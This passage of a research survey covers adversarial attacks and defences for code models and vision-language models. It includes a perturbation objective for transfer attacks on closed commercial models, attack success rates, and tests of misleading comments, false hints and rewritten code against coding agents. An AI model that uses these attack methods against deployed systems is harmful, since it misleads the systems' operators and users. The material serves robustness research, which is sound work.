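F1 on unaltered programs rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and collection, whereas robust image classifiers nearly always lose accuracy. Training with random words in the blanks raised it about as much, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the gradient. The edits seem to work as extra training data for models that still had much room to improve. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit for image classifiers trained on very few pictures, and it disappeared as they added more pictures.

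Training against one edit also helped against five edits in a row. On a Java dataset, five edits lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the adversarially trained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7. Code2seq gained much less from adversarial training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that this is because code2seq takes paths through the syntax tree as input, and one edit can change several paths at once.

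### Declining to answer and reading less

In 2020, Bielik and Vechev combined adversarial training with two other measures, one of which lets the model abstain when it isn't sure of an answer. Abstaining is often sensible for a programming tool, because a wrong type suggestion can mislead a programmer, while a missing one only leaves some work to do. However, a model can look very robust by answering only easy questions, so its robustness means little unless we also know what share of questions it answers.

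They also prune the program's graph, so that the model reads only the parts it needs for a prediction. Edits elsewhere then can't affect the answer. The method trains several models and decides what to remove by solving an optimization problem that takes a lot of computation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that Bielik and Vechev's attack searched greedily through a small number of candidates. A stronger attack might find errors that it missed.

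### Voting over renamed copies

In March 2026, Han, Song and colleagues extended smoothing to code in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*. Their method, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program and randomly selects 90% of the names in each copy. It inserts, replaces or deletes characters in those names, for example turning `env` into `enQv`, and makes the same change wherever the name occurs. The model classifies every copy, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer. The method doesn't require retraining or access to the model's weights.

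They compared it on CodeBERT with two defences that retrain the model. RoPGen trains on programs rewritten in different coding styles. SPACE trains against harmful changes to the embeddings, most of which do not correspond to any real name. The table gives the average success rate of three attacks, MHM, ALERT and CODA.

| Task | No defence | SPACE | RoPGen | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot defective functions | 42.4% | 27.3% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
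| Detect clones | 21.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Voting hardly changed CodeBERT's accuracy, which went from 61.9% to 62.2% on defect detection and stayed at 96.7% on clone detection. It slowed each answer from a few hundredths of a second or less to 0.7 seconds for defects and 1.5 seconds for clones. RoPGen, by comparison, needed 39 hours of preparation for defects and 95 hours for clones.

The clone detection result is more convincing because the model was already accurate. Han and colleagues also tried voting on two larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, and cut ALERT's success rate to about 30% on both. But those models were only 50% and 48% accurate on a yes-or-no task, so the result is weak evidence that voting would protect an accurate model.

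Han and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the vote. Their defence relies on adversarial names being fragile, as early adversarial pictures often were. An attacker could look for names that still cause errors after random changes to their characters, much as the makers of the printed turtle optimized it over many views.

ENBECOME also certifies predictions by counting how many copies an attacker can influence. Suppose a program has ten names, and each copy keeps one and hides the other nine. If the attacker changes $r$ names, a share $r/10$ of the copies keep a changed name, and only those copies can change their votes. When all 100 copies agree, the true share of votes is at least 93%, with 99.9% confidence. Changing four names still leaves at least 53%, a majority, but changing five no longer guarantees one.

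The average certificate covered 1.63 of 6.55 names for defect detection and 2.39 of 8.20 for clone detection. Attacks such as ALERT can rename every variable, so they can easily exceed these limits.

The proof also doesn't match the method. It assumes the selected names are fully hidden, so that nothing the attacker wrote there can influence the vote. But ENBECOME only changes some of their characters, and `enQv` still resembles `env`. The stated guarantee doesn't follow unless the edits remove every trace of the attacker's choice. Replacing the selected names with an "unknown" marker would fix this, but would probably reduce accuracy.

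### Whether protection extends to other changes

Robust training protects an image classifier best against the kind of change it was trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 networks from the L-infinity ranking. This is presumably the accuracy a network loses when the attacker can choose among several norms. Stickers and patches differ even more from the changes an L-infinity budget allows.

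Protection also weakens quickly as the allowed input change grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave a small network 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Defenses for code models protect against a wider range of edits when those edits rely on names. Adversarial training protected code2vec against both renaming and added variables. On clone detection, ENBECOME reduced the success rate of CODA, an attack that changes names as well as loops and branches, from 38.1% to 1.7%. ENBECOME doesn't alter loops or branches, so it probably works by disrupting the new names that CODA chooses.

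Masking every name in a program, a defence with no equivalent for images, doesn't stop every attack that inserts code. Software can delete an unused variable, but as Yefet and colleagues note, no procedure can find all the code that will never run. An attacker can therefore always put misleading code under a condition that is never true but too hard to check.

None of these experiments shows how well a code model resists kinds of edits that were absent from its training data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained and attacked their models with the same eight kinds of edits. Training on seven and attacking with the eighth would test whether a model has learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general or only the kinds it was trained on.

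## Whether larger models still fail

Most of the models in the earlier experiments are small by present standards and answer in a single pass. The commercial models of 2026 were trained on far more images, text and code, and many can write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Some can also run a program to see what it does. Any of these advances might have removed the errors, so attack success rates against CodeBERT or a CIFAR-10 network are a poor guide to current models.

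### Ducks described as rusty metal

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question. Companies keep the weights of the leading models private, so attackers compute their perturbations on image encoders that anyone can download, usually versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

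The attacker starts with a source picture $x_s$, such as a pond with ducks, and a target picture $x_t$, such as a piece of rusty metal in water. The goal is a small change that makes the encoders represent the source picture as if it were the target. In its simplest form, the attack solves

$$\min_\delta \sum_j w_j \Big(1 - \cos\big(f_j(x_s + \delta), \, f_j(x_t)\big)\Big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

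where $f_j(x)$ is the list of numbers from encoder $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that encoder, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The attacker then sends the altered picture to a commercial model and asks for a description.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of an attack of this kind on 1,000 pairs of pictures, using three CLIP encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacked model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the attack's success rates and those of M-Attack, a 2025 method, in the same tests.

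| Model | M-Attack | New attack | New attack, reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

Four earlier attacks succeeded on at most 1% of the first 100 pairs against these models, so a developer who tested only with those would have thought the models were almost immune. When the new attack used one CLIP encoder instead of three, its success rate fell sharply, to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. A perturbation made to fool a single encoder mostly exploits that encoder's faults, as with the older ImageNet networks.

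### How wrong the description has to be

A budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and people can sometimes see the change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged about 30% of the pictures altered at this budget to be perturbed. But people can notice a faint texture and still recognize the object. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors on single pictures altered by this amount, so the correct description probably stays the same in most cases.

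The success rates also depend on how closely the description has to match. Yuan and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.5 as a success, so a successful description could still get much of the target picture wrong. With reasoning on, the average similarity, including failures, was 0.42 for GPT-5.4, 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's successful descriptions averaged at most 0.83, which assumes that every failure scored zero. Some of the gap from a perfect match is harmless, because two fair descriptions of the same picture can differ in many details.

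The newest results use an even looser standard for success. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) counted any similarity of at least 0.3 as a success. They attacked 100 pairs in October 2026, again at 16/255, and used an open model's descriptions of partly covered pictures to choose where to concentrate the change. Without querying the attacked model, they succeeded on 93% of pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 queries per picture to the attacked model, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. But only 22%, 17% and 13% of the attacked models' descriptions contained or implied all three keywords chosen for the target picture.

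People who checked 300 of the results agreed with the automatic judge on 93.7% of them. The conflict between the two teams' figures is a bigger concern than the judge's errors. Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded on 42.1% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found only 9%, despite using a looser threshold. Even with 100 pairs, chance can't explain a gap that large. The choice of pictures, the encoders or the way of querying the model must affect the result a great deal, so a single success rate for one commercial model isn't very reliable.

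The rates may also understate how often the models err. If a model describes the ducks as something other than ducks or rusty metal, the description is wrong, but the attack still counts as a failure.

### Size and reasoning give little protection to vision

The best evidence on size comes from comparing models in the same family, because they have more in common. In the May 2026 tests, the new attack succeeded on 80.6% of pairs against Qwen3-VL-8B and 77.6% against Qwen3-VL-32B, which has four times as many parameters. In the October tests, the larger model did worse, with the attack succeeding on 72% of pairs against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 53% against Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A more capable model may describe the false content more clearly, which would make the attack look more successful.

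*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports an improvement between model generations on a different task. The model must judge whether a picture and its caption match, and the attack alters both. In July 2026 the attack succeeded on 72% of pairs against GPT-4.1 Mini and 50% against GPT-5 Mini, and on 73% against GPT-4.1 Nano and 35% against GPT-5 Nano. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the altered caption may actually fit the picture less well. A model that answered "yes" to every pair would also look perfectly robust.

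Reasoning made almost no difference in the table above. It also made little difference when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack succeeded on 64% of pairs without extended reasoning and 60% with it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts what the model perceives before any reasoning starts, so more reasoning can't recover what the image showed.

An example from February 2026 fits that explanation. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that can zoom in on a picture, examined the middle of an altered image and called it "glitchy", but its final answer was still close to the target picture. Zooming in enlarges the same altered pixels.

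### Predicting what a program returns

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (April 2025) asked 17 language models, most of them released in 2024, what short programs return for given inputs. They used 800 programs written by a language model and 479 questions about people's solutions to programming problems from LeetCode. They altered the programs and ran every altered version to confirm that it still worked.

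Some edits changed the code's structure by replacing every name with a neutral one such as `Var_1`, rewriting conditions in a roundabout form, or adding code that never runs. Others added false text, such as comments that contradict the code next to them or a hint that gives a plausible but wrong output.

The next table gives the percentage of LeetCode questions that each of four models answered correctly when it had to answer immediately, without working through the program.

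| Model | Unaltered | Neutral names | All structural edits | False comments | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 | 51.4 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 37.7 |

The model that was most accurate on unaltered code lost the most accuracy when the code was given neutral names and when it was given false hints. Within a family, though, larger models generally lost less. Lam and colleagues combined the effects of the structural edits and the false text into one weighted average. By that measure, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 23% of its original accuracy, the 70-billion version 20% and the 405-billion version 16%. Qwen2.5 lost 38% at 7 billion parameters and 23% at 72 billion.

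Google's models were an exception to the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than Gemini 1.5 Flash on unaltered programs, but it lost 31% of its accuracy when the programs were altered, compared with 18% for the older model.

### Working through the program first

Asking the models to trace the program step by step before answering reduced the average loss of accuracy from 23% to 14%, and it also raised accuracy on unaltered programs. With tracing, GPT-4o answered 94.4% of the unaltered LeetCode questions correctly, 87.5% with false comments and 94.8% with a false hint. DeepSeek-V3 remained more sensitive to comments, which lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%. Telling it to ignore comments raised its accuracy to 82.1%, but the same instruction had almost no effect when it had to answer without tracing the program first.

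Lam and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows these models' accuracy on the LeetCode questions in April 2025.

| Model | Unaltered | All structural edits | False comments | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 98.3 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
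| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 97.9 |

Long reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of renaming, rewriting and useless code, which had lowered the scores of models that answered at once by up to 28 points. False text still misled some of the reasoning models. More reasoning effort made o3-mini better at resisting false comments but worse at resisting false hints. Some of its high-effort runs reached the 20,000-token limit, so cut-off answers could explain part of the decline, but they can't explain all of it because the average run used only 3,767 tokens.

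The hint also made the models' reasoning longer. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 906 tokens on an unaltered question and 2,597 on one with a false hint. On four questions, QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these cases, it worked out the right output early, then kept rechecking it against the hint until it was repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

A false hint in a comment tests something different from a renamed variable, because a programmer who read the hint might reasonably wonder whether the comment or their own calculation was wrong. The near-perfect results on structural edits are therefore better evidence of whether these models can follow what code does.

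### Translating altered programs

Reasoning has a less consistent effect when a model translates a program into another language. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI for code. In December 2025, they gave 200 examples from each of two collections of altered programs to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout.

The first collection, CoTR, covers Java and Python and uses edits that preserve what a program does, such as exchanging one kind of loop for another. Wu and colleagues ran tests on the translations and measured the share of successes that the edits destroyed:

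$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate on altered programs}}{\text{success rate on unaltered programs}}.$$

All six models were more robust by this measure than older, smaller models such as CodeT5, but the reasoning models tended to lose more than the others. Qwen3 lost the most when translating from Python to Java. It succeeded on 55.8% of unaltered programs and lost 38.3% of those successes when the programs were altered, leaving a success rate of about 34%. Wu and colleagues traced this loss to Java methods that didn't have the form the tests required, so it was partly a formatting failure. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the loss. From Java to Python, Qwen3 succeeded on 88.0% of unaltered programs.

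On the second collection, CodeRobustness, the reasoning models o3, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most robust. This result is weaker evidence because some of the collection's edits delete part of the program. The translation should then change, but the BLEU score still measures overlap with a translation of the original. Edits that delete or rearrange parts of the syntax tree lowered the language models' scores by 26% to 72% and the older models' scores by 56% to 85%. When the edits replaced a function's signature, which includes its name, the older models held up better.

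Size was no advantage in another of their tests, in which models classified C and C++ functions by whether they contained a security flaw. UniXcoder, a small model trained for the task, had an F1 score of about 0.85 out of 1 on unaltered functions, while the six large models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Misleading names and fake safety checks caused errors in all the models. The average relative change in accuracy across the edits was about 4% for GPT-4o, 6% for UniXcoder and 19% for both Gemini and Llama 4. As with earlier vulnerability tests, the large models' losses are hard to interpret because their initial accuracy was low.

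### Repairing rewritten software

Coding agents work under more realistic conditions. An agent is a language model inside a program, often called a scaffold, that lets it search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents could still fix reported bugs after harmless rewrites of the surrounding code. The tests used two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, each with Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B.

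The tasks were 28 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two collections based on real software. For each bug, Mahmud and colleagues made 20 altered copies of the software. Each copy combined three kinds of edit chosen at random from 14, including swapped branches, renamed local variables and dead code. The edits affected a median of about 7% of the lines and always included changes to the files that needed fixing.

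The same agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail to fix it on the next, so the researchers ran every agent 20 times on the original software and once on each altered copy. The table gives the average share of successful repairs for the four models.

| Scaffold and tasks | Original software | Altered software |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 87.7% |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 79.3% |
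| mini-SWE agent, SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 75.7% |

Thirteen of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and collection did worse on altered software, and the loss was statistically significant in six of those 13. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three bugs accounted for about two thirds of that loss.

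The ranking of the models by points lost changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the most. MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent but only 0.5 in OpenCode. Many of the losses are too small to distinguish from chance, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a model's robustness in one agent is not a reliable guide to its robustness in another.

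Even when the agents succeeded, the edits often increased the work required. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful repairs rose by 4% to 23% for all eight combinations.

### What running the code changes

A model that runs a program can read the output instead of predicting it, so false comments no longer matter for that task. Fixing a bug is harder, because the agent has to choose what to run and interpret the results. In one altered project, Kimi K2.5 ran the tests and one failed. It attributed the failure to a harmless string that the researchers had split in two, left the real error in place and submitted a wrong fix.

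Tools can also help an agent undo the attack. MiniMax M2.5 found in one project's history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. Agents did this so often when an altered copy contained many decoys that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. If an attacker wrote the edits into the project from the start, there would be no clean version to restore.

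The agents lost far less accuracy than the models that had to predict outputs immediately, but running code may not be the reason, because the tasks, models and edits also differed. The main comparison is between original and altered software, not between agents that can and cannot run it. Measuring how much running code protects the agents would require having them attempt the same repairs without it.

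### Reliance on names, memory or extra work

Accuracy can fall after a harmless edit for several reasons. The model may have relied on names instead of working out what the code does. It may have memorized a published solution and no longer recognize it. Or the edited program may be harder for both people and models to follow.

Neutral names lowered the scores of the 17 models tested by Lam and colleagues by an average of 8.2 points on the LeetCode questions but only 2.4 points on the programs written by a language model. The researchers attribute the difference to function names, which are meaningful in the LeetCode set but always `f` in the other. Memorization would produce the same pattern, because LeetCode solutions are common on the web and a familiar function name could trigger recall of a problem in the model's training data.

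The errors caused by false comments are harder to explain by memory alone. False comments lowered accuracy by an average of 12.0 points on the programs written by a language model, which are much less likely to have well-known answers, and by 16.0 points on the LeetCode questions.

Researchers could separate memory from reliance on names by keeping a familiar LeetCode name and changing what the function computes. A model that returned the original function's answer would be recalling the problem or trusting the name. Repeating the test with functions written after the model's training ended would show whether names alone can cause the error.

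Wu and colleagues identify overlap between training and test data as a recurring problem in research on code models. It could also affect the agents, because the projects they repaired are public. If memorized fixes caused the losses, the losses would likely be larger on SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, than on SWE-bench Pro, released in 2025. However, the average losses were larger on SWE-bench Pro with both scaffolds. This is slight evidence against memorization, although the two collections also differ in difficulty and in the projects they cover.

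Extra work accounts for some of the results better than the other two explanations do. Adding code that never runs lowered the 17 models' scores by an average of 6.5 points, and such code gives a reader more to trace. Roundabout conditions lowered scores by only 1.6 points, so unusual structure alone does little harm. In the agent study, some of the dead code contained words from the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 searched one project for such a word and found a list of decoys, which would have slowed down a programmer running the same search.

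An edit can raise accuracy without improving understanding. When Lam and colleagues asked models to find an input that produces a given output, false comments slightly raised average accuracy. Many inputs can be correct in this task, so some models could follow the comments, skip parts of the program and still reach a valid answer.

### Random edits and searched edits

None of these tests on large code models searched for the most harmful edits. Lam and colleagues used fixed rules and messages written in advance, and Wu and colleagues took altered programs from published collections. Mahmud and colleagues chose edits at random, so they describe the losses they measured as lower bounds.

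A test with random names would have missed most of the weakness of GGNN, the graph network from the earlier renaming tests. The coding agents' small performance losses may likewise understate their weakness.

Unlike the tests on code agents, the picture attacks searched for changes that cause errors, although they did so on open encoders instead of the commercial models themselves. Comparing their success rates with the agents' losses therefore can't show that large models handle code more reliably than pictures. An attacker with access to a commercial model's own encoder could probably succeed more often.

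An attacker could search for edits that make an agent fail by testing them on the agent itself, but would need many runs to evaluate each edit. Duan and colleagues rely on the confidence scores of the classifiers they attack, which fall gradually as an edit gets closer to working. An agent's repair either passes the tests or fails them, and the outcome varies between attempts. Searching on a small open model and then trying the results on the agent, as Wang and colleagues did with code search, would require fewer runs of the agent.

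The evidence also predates the newest models. The image tests include several models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but their makers have since released newer ones. For predicting program outputs, the reasoning models in the table date from early 2025, and they were already so accurate under structural edits that they had little room to improve. Harder programs, with edits found by searching against an open reasoning model, would test their successors better.
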